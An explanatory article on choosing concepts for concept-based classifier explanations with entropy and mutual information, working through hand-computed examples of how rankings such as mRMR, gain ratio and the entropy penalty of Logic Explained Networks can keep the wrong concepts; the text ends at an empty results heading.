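# Choosing which concepts to keep in an explanation with entropy and mutual information, and how the choice goes wrong

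## Concepts, entropy and mutual information

A concept-based explanation explains a classifier's decision using properties that people have names for. For a program that identifies birds in photographs, one such explanation might be "robin, because of the red breast and the thin beak". Other kinds of explanation would highlight pixels or show similar photographs. There are often hundreds of candidate properties, so many methods rank them and keep the top few. Some of the best-known rankings use entropy, mutual information or something derived from them.

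### Concepts and the classifiers built on them

A concept is a property that has a human-readable name and whose presence or degree someone can score for each input. "Red breast" is a concept, unlike a single pixel. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) also count more abstract properties, such as "night time".

A concept-based classifier predicts the class from concept scores. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, write it as a function f that takes k scores between 0 and 1 and returns class memberships. Rescaled clinical measurements can serve as the concepts. For photographs, a second model, g, must first turn pixels into concept scores.

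Combining the two gives a concept bottleneck model, f(g(x)), which first predicts the concept scores from the raw input x and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one for a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, in which crowdworkers had marked 312 yes-or-no attributes. Workers sometimes disagreed, for example on whether a belly was red or rufous, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same concepts. They then dropped any attribute present in fewer than ten species, which left 112. Their most accurate bottleneck version misidentified 19.9% of the test birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network with a bottleneck layer of the same size. Although less accurate, the concept bottleneck model lets a user change a concept score and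 see how the prediction changes.

### Why most candidates have to go

A list of 112 concepts is short for this field. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that other well-known methods used 660 and 1,197. More recent bottleneck models rely on vision-language models, which can score any phrase against any image without human annotation. These bottleneck models typically have thousands of candidate concepts, according to Panousis and Marcos (2026) in *Clarity*.

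People have trouble using explanations with many concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues show an explanation of the single answer "bedroom" that uses 37 concepts, with weights from +4.2 for "bed" down to −0.1 for "flower". They recruited 125 people online, gave some of them explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and asked them to tick the concepts they could see in each image. Participants found 71.7% of the concepts present when given 8, 61.0% when given 16, and 56.8% when given 32, while the median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. When asked to choose a length, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64.

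The study is better evidence about effort than about understanding. Participants' success at guessing the model's output barely changed with the number of concepts (64.8%, 63.2% and 63.6%), and it was only slightly above the 60.0% of a group that saw only example images. Individuals also varied widely, and most knew little about machine learning; a developer looking for a fault might tolerate a longer list. The limit of 32 is still in use, however. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses the study to judge the length of its explanations, and most of those it reports contain eight concepts or fewer.

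### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a variable. If Y takes the value y with probability p(y), then

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who always bets on heads will seldom be wrong. Entropy is largest when all values are equally likely, so 200 equally common species come to log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

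The 90/10 coin is a fair model of a bird concept, since Koh and colleagues report a ratio of about 1 to 9 between the rarer and the more common value of their average concept. Several concepts together cannot have more entropy than the sum of their separate entropies. If each has 0.47 bits, a complete account that identifies a bird's species among 200 equally common ones needs a rough minimum of 17 concepts. An explanation of one species can be shorter, because it only has to distinguish that species from the rest.

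Knowing a concept C usually removes some of the uncertainty about the class. To find out how much remains, take the entropy of Y among the inputs that have the concept, do the same for the inputs that lack it, and average the two in proportion to the size of the groups. This is the conditional entropy H(Y|C), and it is zero only if the concept fully determines the class. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

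I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C).

The table has four equally common species and four concepts. "Red breast" and "red chest" come from an example in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), and the rest of the table is made up.

| Species | Red breast | Red chest | Long beak | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | no | yes | yes |
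| D | no | no | no | yes |

Before anyone looks at the bird, the uncertainty about its species is 2 bits. Learning whether it has a red breast leaves two equally likely species either way, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information between "red breast" and the species is 1 bit. "Wings" has 0 mutual information with the species because it leaves the uncertainty at 2 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(C) − H(C|Y). Conditional entropy is never negative, so I(C;Y) cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. A yes-or-no concept therefore provides at most 1 bit, and one present in a tenth of the inputs provides at most 0.47 bits, however closely it tracks the class. This limit also depends on the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared two image collections in which "dog" is present in 12.0% and 0.5% of the images. By the formula above, the concept can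 provide up to 0.53 bits in the first collection and less than 0.05 in the second.

Conditional mutual information is what a concept tells about the class to someone who already knows other concepts, here written Z:

I(C;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|C,Z).

In the table, "red chest" gives 1 bit of information about the species on its own, but adds nothing once "red breast" is known. "Long beak" still adds 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species. Writers on feature selection call a concept's mutual information with the class its relevance, and its mutual information with the concepts already chosen its redundancy. A ranking by relevance alone gives "red breast", "red chest" and "long beak" the same score of 1 bit. If the first two are kept, half of the original uncertainty remains.

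Prior knowledge can also make a concept more informative. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (Vergara and Estévez, 2015) gives an example with three independent yes-or-no variables, each as likely to be true as false. The class is positive if x₁ is true, or if exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is true. On its own, x₂ provides 0 bits about the class, because the class is positive in three cases out of four whether x₂ is true or false. To someone who already knows x₃, x₂ provides 0.31 bits, as much as x₁ provides on its own. A method that scores concepts one at a time will rank x₂ and x₃ last and may well discard both.

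These formulas were all in use before they were applied to concepts. Decision-tree programs of the 1980s split their data on the attribute with the largest information gain, which is another name for the mutual information between attribute and class. In the 1990s Roberto Battiti applied the idea to feature selection, picking variables one at a time and balancing relevance against redundancy. Recent work, such as that of Chen and colleagues, applies the same trade-off to concepts.

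Three conditions in the data make such scores hard to interpret: correlated concepts, rare concepts and class imbalance. Concepts are correlated when the presence of one changes the probability of another. A concept is rare when its base rate, the share of inputs in which it is present, is low. Classes are imbalanced when some have many more inputs than others.

The concepts in the bird data are correlated because of how the data are labelled. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that every training bird of a species has the same concepts, and that an attribute such as wing colour is split into separate yes-or-no concepts, one per colour. Researchers often remove rare concepts before any ranking starts. For a second model, which grades arthritis in knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues removed 8 of 18 clinical features, so no later explanation of that model can mention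 them. Each feature was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, which left too few positive examples to learn from, and keeping the features made the grading worse.

### Two quantities with the same name

Papers on concept selection use the word "entropy" in two senses. The first is the one above: H(Y|C) measures how uncertain the class is given a concept, and it depends on how concept and class occur together in the data. The second belongs to a trained model. Suppose the model attaches an importance weight αⱼ to each concept, and the weights add up to one. Then

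H(α) = −Σ αⱼ log₂ αⱼ

measures how widely the importance is spread. Four equal weights give 2 bits, and a single weight of one gives 0. Barbiero and colleagues derive the weights from the strength of the network's connections to each concept, and they penalise H(α) during training so that the network settles on a few concepts.

Both quantities are low in a good short explanation, so they are easy to confuse, but either can be low without the other. Low weight entropy suggests a short list of concepts, which can still be uninformative. In the four-species example, a model with all its weight on "wings" has a weight entropy of 0 but leaves the full 2 bits of uncertainty about the species. A model that divides its weight evenly between "red breast" and "long beak" has a weight entropy of 1 bit and leaves no uncertainty.

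### Relevant to what?

The label is the true class in the data, and the output is what the classifier predicts. A concept can be relevant to the label, to the output, or to the change in output when someone changes the concept. A score for one of these kinds of relevance is not evidence for another.

Mutual information with the label involves no classifier. Chen and colleagues compute it before they train their network, and the figure would be the same for a good classifier, a bad one, and one that ignores the concept entirely. Mutual information with the output does depend on the classifier, though only through the pattern of its answers: a high value means that concept and answer tend to occur together. Neither number settles what the classifier would have answered had the concept been different and everything else the same. That takes an intervention, in which an experimenter sets the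 concept to a chosen value, holds the rest fixed and records the prediction. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect on a classifier f for images I as

E[f(I) | do(C=1)] − E[f(I) | do(C=0)],

the average output with the concept put in minus the average output with it taken out.

Goyal and colleagues also built a case in which a concept is associated with a network's output but has no effect on it. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. If the two orientations are equally common, colour carries 0.53 bits about the label, out of a possible 1. With enough training data, recolouring a bar did not change the network's answer, so colour had zero causal effect. But if a network gets every orientation right, its outputs match the labels, so colour also carries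 0.53 bits about the output. TCAV, a widely used method that represents concepts as directions in a network's internal activations, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably caused this misleading score. The bars are a toy problem, chosen because they are easy to recolour, but one clear case is enough to show that association does not imply a causal effect.

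A concept can also affect a classifier's output without sharing any information with it. If a classifier follows Vergara and Estévez's rule exactly, its output shares 0 bits with x₂, yet flipping x₂ changes the answer whenever x₁ is false, which is half the time. The average effect is also zero, because the flips turn as many answers positive as negative, so only a count of changed answers reveals the dependence.

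Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same gap in health records. They fitted a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They divided the credit for its predictions using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The version of the rule that follows correlations gave body mass index a share, while the version that intervenes on the features gave it none. They argue that each version answers a legitimate question. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the correlational version recovered more of the 40. The interventional version did far better at finding what would lower a loan applicant's predicted risk of default. Explaining a classifier raises the second kind of question.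 According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the field, most feature-attribution methods nevertheless compute associations, and the assumptions that would make their scores causal are rarely stated and hold even less often.

Changing a concept inside a model is also different from changing it in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. A bottleneck model can use swelling to predict an arthritis grade, so overwriting the swelling score can change the prediction, even though making a patient's knee swell would not cause arthritis.

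## A classifier whose rule is known, worked by hand

Suppose a classifier warns of slippery roads in photographs. It outputs "yes" if concept A, "wet road", or concept D, "ice", is present, and "no" otherwise. Half of the photographs show a wet road and a tenth show ice, independently of each other. The dataset also records a third concept, B, "umbrellas", which the classifier never uses. B agrees with A in 90% of the photographs, and the other 10% are split evenly between wet roads without umbrellas and umbrellas without wet roads. Given A, B is independent of D. Because we know the rule and all the probabilities, we can compute the scores exactly and compare them with what the classifier does.

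### A top-two list that keeps the wrong concept

The answer is "no" only when the road is neither wet nor icy, which happens in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the photographs. The other 55% get a "yes", so the output Y has an entropy of 0.9928 bits. Each concept's mutual information with Y is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces this entropy.

- If A is present, the answer is always "yes" and no uncertainty remains. If A is absent, the answer is "yes" 10% of the time, which leaves 0.4690 bits. The average is 0.2345, so I(A;Y) = 0.9928 − 0.2345 = 0.7583.
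- If B is present, the road is wet 90% of the time and merely icy another 1%, so the answer is "yes" 91% of the time (0.4365 bits). If B is absent, the figure is 10% + 9% = 19% (0.7015 bits). The average is 0.5690, so I(B;Y) = 0.4238.
- If D is present, the answer is always "yes". If D is absent, which is nine times out of ten, the answer depends on A alone and is a fair coin toss. The average is 0.9, so I(D;Y) = 0.0928.

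We can see what the classifier depends on by flipping one concept at a time and counting how often its answer changes. Flipping A changes the answer whenever there is no ice, and flipping D changes it whenever the road is not wet.

| Concept | Base rate | Information about the output (bits) | Information added once A is known (bits) | Answers changed by flipping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wet road | 0.5 | 0.758 | – | 90% |
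| B, umbrellas | 0.5 | 0.424 | 0 | 0% |
| D, ice | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.234 | 50% |

Ranking the concepts by mutual information and keeping the top two gives "wet road, umbrellas". This pair includes a concept that the classifier ignores and leaves out one of the two that it uses. Verleysen, Rossi and François describe the same failure in *Advances in Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (2009) for any two features that are both relevant and highly correlated.

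An explanation that keeps only A and B would score well on a fidelity test, because someone who predicts the classifier's answer from those two concepts will be right 95% of the time. The other 5% are the photographs that show ice on a road that is not wet, and these are the ones in which the user most needs to be told about ice.

D scores low partly because it is rare. If ice were as common as wet roads, D would score 0.311 and B only 0.172, and the top-two list would be correct. D overtakes B when the base rate of ice reaches about 0.34. Flipping D changes half of the answers at all these base rates, since the road is not wet half of the time. The score therefore changes with the composition of the dataset, even though the rule and D's part in it stay the same.

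### Scoring a concept against those already kept

The obvious fix is to keep A first and then measure what each remaining concept adds. Once A is known, 0.234 bits of uncertainty about the output remain. B removes none of it, because the classifier does not use B and any connection between B and the output is through A. D removes all of it, so D now takes second place, and the list "wet road, ice" predicts every output.

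D adds more after A (0.234 bits) than it provides on its own (0.093 bits). The reason is visible in Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, who split the information that a candidate concept C adds to a kept set S into three terms:

I(C;Y|S) = I(C;Y) − I(C;S) + I(C;S|Y).

The first two terms are relevance and redundancy. The third, which Brown and colleagues call conditional redundancy, measures how strongly the candidate and the kept concepts depend on each other among inputs with the same answer. Wet roads and ice are independent overall, but among the "yes" answers a road that is not wet must be icy. This dependence makes the third term 0.142 bits. For D the sum is 0.093 − 0 + 0.142, or 0.234 when computed from the unrounded terms. For B it is 0.424 − 0.531 + 0.107 = 0.

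Many selection methods use only the first two terms. The best known is minimum redundancy, maximum relevance, or mRMR, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2005 in *Feature selection based on mutual information*. It adds concepts one at a time, each time choosing the candidate with the highest value of

I(C;Y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(C;K),

where the sum runs over the concepts K already kept and |S| is their number. In other words, it subtracts the candidate's average redundancy from its relevance. With A kept, B scores 0.424 − 0.531 = −0.107 and D scores 0.093 − 0 = 0.093, so mRMR also puts D second. Matryoshka concept bottleneck models apply the same kind of score to image attributes.

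The scores put the concepts in the right order, but their values are wrong, since the true contributions are 0 and 0.234 bits. Peng and colleagues claimed that mRMR is equivalent to choosing by conditional mutual information. Brown and colleagues show that this is incorrect, because mRMR leaves out the third term, which amounts to assuming that concepts are independent of each other within each class.

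The order can also go wrong when redundancy gets too little weight. An older criterion by Battiti multiplies the summed redundancy by a weight β that the user chooses. Battiti often got the best results with β = 1, but had little theory to explain why. In the slippery-road example, any β below 0.62 puts umbrellas back ahead of ice. mRMR divides the sum by |S| instead, so the weight falls as the list grows. Suppose the kept set already holds A and a concept unrelated to all the others, such as "photograph taken on a Tuesday". The average redundancy of B then falls to 0.266, its score rises to 0.158, and it beats D.

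Restoring the third term does not help if the averaging stays. Joint mutual information, which Brown and colleagues recommend for its balance of accuracy and stability on small samples, restores the term but keeps the averaging. In the case with the Tuesday concept, it wrongly ranks B above D, with scores of 0.212 and 0.164. A criterion that Fleuret proposed in 2004 ranks them correctly. It scores each candidate by the least information it adds to any single kept concept, which is 0 for B, because A already covers it, and 0.093 for D.

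### Exact copies

If umbrellas appear in exactly the photographs that show a wet road, B is a copy of A. Each has 0.758 bits of mutual information with the output, but neither adds any once the other is known. A test that keeps a concept only if it adds information beyond what all the others provide will therefore discard both. Vergara and Estévez raise this objection to such tests, using an example in which the class equals one of two identical features.

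Removing concepts one at a time avoids the double loss. Suppose the search starts with A, B and D and drops B, which adds nothing to the other two. A is now the only source of the information it shared with B, and it adds 0.9 bits beyond what D provides, so the search keeps it. The search could equally have dropped A and kept B. Which one appears in the explanation depends only on the order in which the program checks them.

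A larger dataset of this kind cannot distinguish the rules "A or D", "B or D" and "A or B or D". A and B agree in every photograph, so the three rules always give the same answer, and any statistic computed from the recorded concepts and answers is the same for all three. Flipping A while holding B and D fixed does distinguish them, because the answer changes in 90% of cases under the first rule, never under the second, and in 45% under the third. To do this, the experimenter has to create combinations that never occur in the data, such as a wet road without umbrellas, and creating them convincingly is the main difficulty with interventions on real models.

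Whether a concept is redundant also depends on what the model can compute. *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (Beraha, Metelli and colleagues, 2019) proves that conditional mutual information limits how much removing features can increase an ideal predictor's error, but a real model may be far from ideal. The paper's counterexample has two features, Z and e^Z, and a target that is a weighted sum of the two. Either feature determines the other, so each adds practically no information once the other is known. A linear model still needs both because it cannot compute e^Z from Z. Many concept bottleneck models have a linear final layer, so they may need a concept even when it is redundant in the data.

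### Exclusive-or

Individual scores can also miss every concept that a classifier uses. Suppose a classifier flags cars with one headlight out. It answers "yes" if exactly one of "left headlight lit" and "right headlight lit" is present (an exclusive-or rule), so changing either concept alone always changes the answer. If each headlight is lit in half of the photographs, independently of the other, the answer is "yes" half the time whether or not the left one is lit, and the same is true for the right one. Each concept on its own therefore provides 0 bits of information about the answer, while the pair provides 1 bit, which is enough to determine it.

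A search that adds one concept at a time fails here because neither headlight alone gives any information about the answer. Brown and colleagues advise stopping once no remaining concept adds information, so the search would end without choosing any. Even conditional mutual information does not help if the search chooses another concept first. A third concept that matches the answer 60% of the time but plays no part in the rule would score 0.029 bits and be chosen first, after which each headlight would still add 0. A list of two concepts would then contain at most one headlight and leave 0.971 of the original 1 bit unexplained.

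Searching backwards from the full list works, because removing either headlight loses information. Vergara and Estévez note that backward searches usually find better sets for this reason, though they require more computation. The relevance-minus-redundancy score fails in either direction, because both of its terms are zero for the two headlights and it omits the third term, which contains the whole bit.

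A score of exactly zero depends on the balance in the data. If each headlight is lit in 60% of the photographs, each concept on its own provides 0.028 bits, which is still a poor indication that the concept decides every answer.

### Rare concepts and rare classes

Mutual information averages over all inputs, so a concept that determines the output for only a few of them scores low. For example, suppose a concept is present in 1% of inputs and always forces a "yes", while the other inputs are split evenly between "yes" and "no". The output has an entropy of 0.9999 bits. Once we know whether the concept is present, the entropy is 0 bits for the 1% of inputs that have it and 1 bit for the rest, which averages 0.99 bits. The concept's score is the difference, 0.0099 bits.

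Another concept is present in half of all inputs and raises the probability of "yes" from 0.4 to 0.6. Knowing whether it is present reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.971 bits, so it scores 0.029 bits, almost three times as much as the rare concept. Yet it never determines the answer for any input, and it changes the probability by only 0.2, while the rare concept changes it by 0.5. The ranking is defensible as a description of the classifier's average behaviour, but it ranks the wrong concept first for a person who wants to know why an input with the rare concept got a "yes".

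Dividing each score by the concept's entropy reverses the order. The rare concept, with a base rate of 1%, has an entropy of 0.0808 bits, so its score becomes 0.0099/0.0808 = 0.123. The common concept has an entropy of 1 bit, so its score stays at 0.029. The divided score is the fraction of the concept's entropy that knowing the output removes.

Rare classes impose a similar limit. Suppose a concept marks exactly one of 200 equally common species and is never wrong. It is present in only 0.5% of inputs, which caps its mutual information with the species at 0.045 bits, less than 1% of the 7.64 bits needed to identify every species. A concept that truly belongs to 100 of the 200 species scores 0.046 bits even if annotators mark it correctly only 62.5% of the time. A ranking over all classes therefore puts a nearly random mark of a common property slightly above a perfect mark of one species.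 Scoring each concept separately for each species, against all the others combined, at least lets the perfect marker rank first for its own species.

The bird data are an extreme case of this effect. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts, so knowing the species leaves no uncertainty about any concept, and H(C|Y) is zero. The mutual information between a concept and the species is then the concept's entropy. Ranking concepts by their relevance to the species therefore only orders them by how close their base rates are to one half. Dividing by the concept's entropy gives every concept a score of 1, which leaves them unranked.

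### Scores estimated from a sample

So far the probabilities have been exact. In practice, researchers count how often each combination of concept and class occurs in a sample and put the observed frequencies into the formula. These scores tend to be too high. Even if a concept has nothing to do with the class, it will turn up slightly more often in some classes than in others by chance, and these differences raise the score. The true mutual information of such a concept is zero, and since the estimate can't be negative, no underestimates offset the overestimates.

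The average size of the error follows from a standard statistical test. Let the concept have a values and the class b values, and let the sample contain N inputs. If the two are independent, multiplying the estimated mutual information by 2N ln 2 gives the likelihood-ratio statistic for independence. In large samples this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with (a − 1)(b − 1) degrees of freedom, and the mean of such a distribution equals its degrees of freedom. An irrelevant concept therefore scores on average about

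(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

For a yes-or-no concept, 200 classes and 6,000 examples (roughly half of the bird photographs), this comes to 199/8,318, or 0.024 bits. That is more than half of the 0.045 bits that a perfect marker of one species can score. For a yes-or-no output and the same sample, it is only about 0.0001 bits, so the slippery-road scores would be nearly correct.

The formula is a first approximation and is less reliable for rare concepts. Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) passes on a warning about the same problem, that the chi-square test is valid only if every combination has an expected count above four. With 30 photographs per species, a concept needs a base rate of more than 13% to meet that condition. The formula also assumes that the concept varies within classes. Labels like those of Koh and colleagues are constant within each species, so the upward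 bias disappears, but it returns when scoring individual annotators' marks or a network's predictions.

Conditional scores need far more data. Estimating what a candidate adds to three yes-or-no concepts requires dividing the sample into the eight combinations of their values and estimating the mutual information within each. The bias is then eight times as large, about 0.19 bits in the bird example. With five kept concepts there are 32 combinations, and 6,000 photographs provide fewer than one for each combination and species. As Brown and colleagues explain, this is why the field developed criteria such as mRMR, which compare concepts only in pairs. The redundancy between two yes-or-no concepts is easy to estimate from a few thousand inputs, but these criteria omit the third term, which leads to the failures described above.

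The bias also makes it hard to know when a list is long enough. True mutual information never falls when a concept is added to the set. Estimates based on counts never fall either, and useless concepts can raise them by chance. Other estimators can fall, but Verleysen and colleagues point out that such a drop comes from estimation error and isn't a sound reason to stop. They use resampling to decide when to end the search. A simple check along these lines is to shuffle the class labels, which destroys any real connection between the concepts and the classes, and compute the scores again. If a concept's original score is no higher than its shuffled scores, the score is no evidence that the concept is relevant.

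### Attributes with many values, and the gain ratio

The factor (a − 1) in the formula makes the bias grow with the number of values. An attribute with nine values has eight times the bias of a yes-or-no attribute. Quinlan describes a medical task in which information gain, the decision-tree name for mutual information, selected the patient's age, divided into nine ranges. Specialists judged age less relevant than other attributes.

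Quinlan gives two arguments that gain is generally biased toward attributes with many values. Splitting one value of an attribute into two never lowers the gain, and leaves it unchanged only if both halves have the same proportions of classes. That seldom happens in a finite sample, even when the split is meaningless. The extreme case is an attribute with so many random values that no two training examples share one, like a serial number. It identifies every training example and so has the largest gain possible, although it has no bearing on the class.

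*Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio* (Harris, 2001) shows the effect in a survey of 1,473 Indonesian women, where the task is to predict whether a woman uses contraception. On the full data, the number of children has the highest gain, at 0.113 bits, and the woman's age comes second, at 0.045. In a random sample of ten women, age has the highest gain, at 0.771 bits, and the number of children has 0.571. Age has 34 possible values, and six of the ten women were the only ones of their age in the sample.

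Quinlan's remedy, the gain ratio, divides the gain by the entropy of the attribute's own values. A serial number has very high entropy, so its gain ratio is low. The same division put the rare concept ahead of the common one above. Quinlan also reports a benefit on a task with 551 objects and only yes-or-no attributes, where the gain ratio produced a tree of 143 nodes and the smallest tree known before had 175.

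The gain ratio divides a concept's gain by the concept's own entropy, and Quinlan warned that this might favour attributes whose entropy is very low. Among yes-or-no concepts, those are the very rare and the very common ones. If the answers are split evenly across 6,000 inputs, a concept present in just one input matches the answer perfectly when it is present, but only because there is a single example. Its gain is 0.00017 bits and its own entropy is 0.0023 bits, so its ratio is 0.07, more than double the 0.029 of the common concept that shifts the probability from 0.4 to 0.6.

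Quinlan therefore applied the ratio only to attributes with at least average gain. This rule removes the concept seen once, but it also removes useful rare concepts. The concept that forces a "yes" in 1% of inputs has a gain of 0.0099 bits, and the common one has a gain of 0.029 bits. Their average is 0.0195 bits, so the rule excludes the rare concept even though its ratio is higher.

Harris compares two ways of dividing 50 examples, both with a gain of 0.322 bits. The first makes groups of 10 and 40, and the second keeps the group of 10 but splits the 40 into ten groups of 4. The entropies of the divisions are 0.722 and 3.379 bits. Dividing the gain by each entropy gives a gain ratio of 0.446 for the first division, much higher than the 0.095 for the second. Harris concludes that using the gain ratio tends to produce lopsided trees, which can help or hurt depending on the problem. *Information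 gain ratio correction* (2018) proposes an amended ratio to reduce this tendency.

Researchers disagree about what to use in its place. In simulations, White and Liu (1994), in *Bias in Information-Based Measures in Decision Tree Induction*, found that the gain ratio is still biased towards attributes with many values. They recommended chi-square tests, which take the number of values into account. Kononenko (1995), in *On Biases in Estimating Multi-Valued Attributes*, found instead that as the number of values grows, the gain ratio falls for informative attributes and rises for irrelevant ones. Chi-square tests showed a similar bias in that study and also failed to separate better attributes from worse ones. Kononenko proposed a measure based on how briefly the data can be described. Its value falls slightly as the number of values grows.

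The bird data avoid the many-values problem because each wing colour is a separate yes-or-no concept. Quinlan also notes that a preference for attributes with many values cannot arise if every attribute has two. But the colour concepts are still correlated, and dividing by entropy does not correct for correlation. In the slippery-road example, the divided scores are 0.758 for wet road, 0.424 for umbrellas and 0.198 for ice. Division raises the score for ice relative to the score for umbrellas, but the top two concepts are still wet road and umbrellas, which is the wrong pair.

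## Logic Explained Networks and their entropy penalty

The scores in the slippery-road example all come from counting concepts and answers. A Logic Explained Network selects its concepts during training, using a penalty on the entropy of its importance weights to help. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of classifiers that take concept scores as input and explain their predictions with logical formulas. For the class "human", such a formula might be "(nose and lips) or (feet and hair and ears)". The network can classify inputs itself, or it can learn to imitate an existing black-box classifier and supply formulas for it.

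Barbiero and colleagues posted the version with the entropy penalty in 2021 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2022. Its distinctive part is the first layer, which they call the entropy layer.

### From weights to a formula

Each class has its own entropy layer, so a network for 200 bird species has 200 of them, and each can select different concepts. The steps below follow one class with three concepts.

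1. For each concept, add up the absolute values of the weights that connect it to the neurons of the layer. Suppose the three sums, written γ, are 3, 2 and 1.
2. Convert the sums into importance weights that add up to one, using the softmax function αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(γₗ/τ). The user sets τ, the temperature. At τ = 1 the importance weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Higher temperatures bring them closer together, and lower ones give nearly everything to the largest.
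3. Divide the importance weights by the largest of them. The top concept now has a score of 1, and the others have 0.368 and 0.135.
4. Multiply the input's concept scores by these numbers, and pass the results through the layer and the rest of the network to get the prediction.
5. For the explanation, keep only the concepts whose rescaled score is at least 0.5. Here only the first concept qualifies.
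6. Build a truth table with one row per input. Each row lists the kept concepts and the network's output, all rounded to yes or no at 0.5.
7. Turn every row with the answer "yes" into a conjunction: the concepts that are present, and the negations of those that are absent. Join the conjunctions with "or".

Standard algorithms can then shorten the formula. For instance, "(Person and nose) or (not person and nose)" reduces to "nose". One of the shortest formulas for the bird data identifies a black-billed cuckoo by its grey legs and brown crown.

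The program filters conjunctions once more when it builds a formula for a whole class. It ranks them by how many inputs they cover and adds them in that order until the formula stops getting more accurate on a validation set, which is data held back for such choices. A conjunction that covers a rare combination of concepts comes late in this order and can improve accuracy only a little.

### What the penalty measures

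Training minimises the loss

L = L_pred + λ Σ H(αⁱ),

where the sum runs over the classes i. The first term is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy), which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The second adds up H(α), the weight entropy introduced earlier, over all the classes, and the user sets its strength, λ.

H(α) depends only on the importance weights, so base rates, class sizes and correlations between concepts affect training only through the first term. In the slippery-road example, a network could reach zero error with "wet road" and "ice", and giving importance to "umbrellas" as well would only raise the penalty. Training can therefore find the pair that the top-two ranking missed.

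The network can also learn exclusive-or rules, because it works with all the concepts at once. *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) uses such a rule as the example for its software, with λ = 0.00001.

Differentiating H(α) shows that the penalty raises the weight sum of every concept whose importance exceeds 2^(−H), with H in bits, and lowers the rest. For importance weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the entropy is 1.20 bits and the threshold is 0.435, so the penalty raises the first concept's weight sum and lowers the other two. The penalty therefore favours the concept that already has the largest importance weight, even if it is the wrong concept, unless the classification loss counteracts it.

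A rough calculation suggests that the increase in classification loss from dropping a useful concept usually outweighs the reduction in the penalty, even for rare concepts. In the earlier example of a concept that is present in 1% of inputs and always forces a "yes", ignoring the concept adds 0.0099 bits to the classification loss. Spreading the importance evenly over two concepts instead of one adds λ × 1 bit to the penalty for each class. At λ = 10⁻³, the highest value in the main experiments, this is 0.002 bits for two classes. The penalty alone would favor dropping such a concept only if its base rate were below about 0.2%.

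Rare classes are more likely to lose a concept they need, because the penalty weights every class equally while the classification loss weights every input equally. Suppose only one concept separates two similar species, each making up a share s of the inputs. Dropping it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty on those inputs, which adds 2s bits to the average classification loss. Keeping it adds at most 2λ to the penalty, and at that maximum the two increases are equal when s = λ. At the value used for the birds, λ = 10⁻⁴, only species that make up less than one photograph in 10,000 would be at risk.

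### The threshold, and concepts that fall below it

Dividing one importance weight by another cancels the denominator of the softmax, so the rescaled score of concept j is exp((γⱼ − γ_max)/τ). This is at least 0.5 when

γ_max − γⱼ ≤ τ ln 2.

A concept stays in the formula if its weight sum is within about 0.69 times the temperature of the largest sum. If three concepts have sums of 3, 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 keeps only the first. A temperature of 5 widens the margin to 3.47 and keeps all three, with scores of 1, 0.82 and 0.67. The user chooses the temperature, so the number of concepts kept depends on that choice as well as on the weights.

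The margin is a difference, not a ratio, so the overall size of the weights matters. At τ = 2 the margin is 1.39, so sums of 3, 2 and 1 leave two concepts. Doubling every weight gives sums of 6, 4 and 2, which leave only one.

A concept whose score falls below the threshold is left out of the formula, but the network still uses it to make predictions, scaled by its score. For example, a concept with a score of 0.49 enters the layer at 49% of its original strength. Barbiero and colleagues point out that the network learns to predict without a concept as its score approaches zero, but a score can be well above zero and still fall below the threshold.

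A layer with a single neuron shows how much this can matter. Its weights are 3, 2 and 1, its temperature is 1 and its bias is −3.5, and the answer is "yes" if the total is positive. The rescaled scores shrink the second and third inputs, so the three concepts contribute 3, 0.74 and 0.14 when present. The first concept is not enough alone (3 − 3.5 is negative) or with the third, but with the second the total is 0.24, so the network's rule is "first and second". The formula contains only the first concept, so it is wrong for every input that has the first concept without the second. If each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others, the formula's fidelity is 75%.

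The opposite error can also occur, where a concept has a large weight sum but no effect on the output. This happens, for example, when the concept feeds only two neurons, with equal weights, and the next layer subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. Intervening on the concept would reveal both errors.

### Results on four datasets

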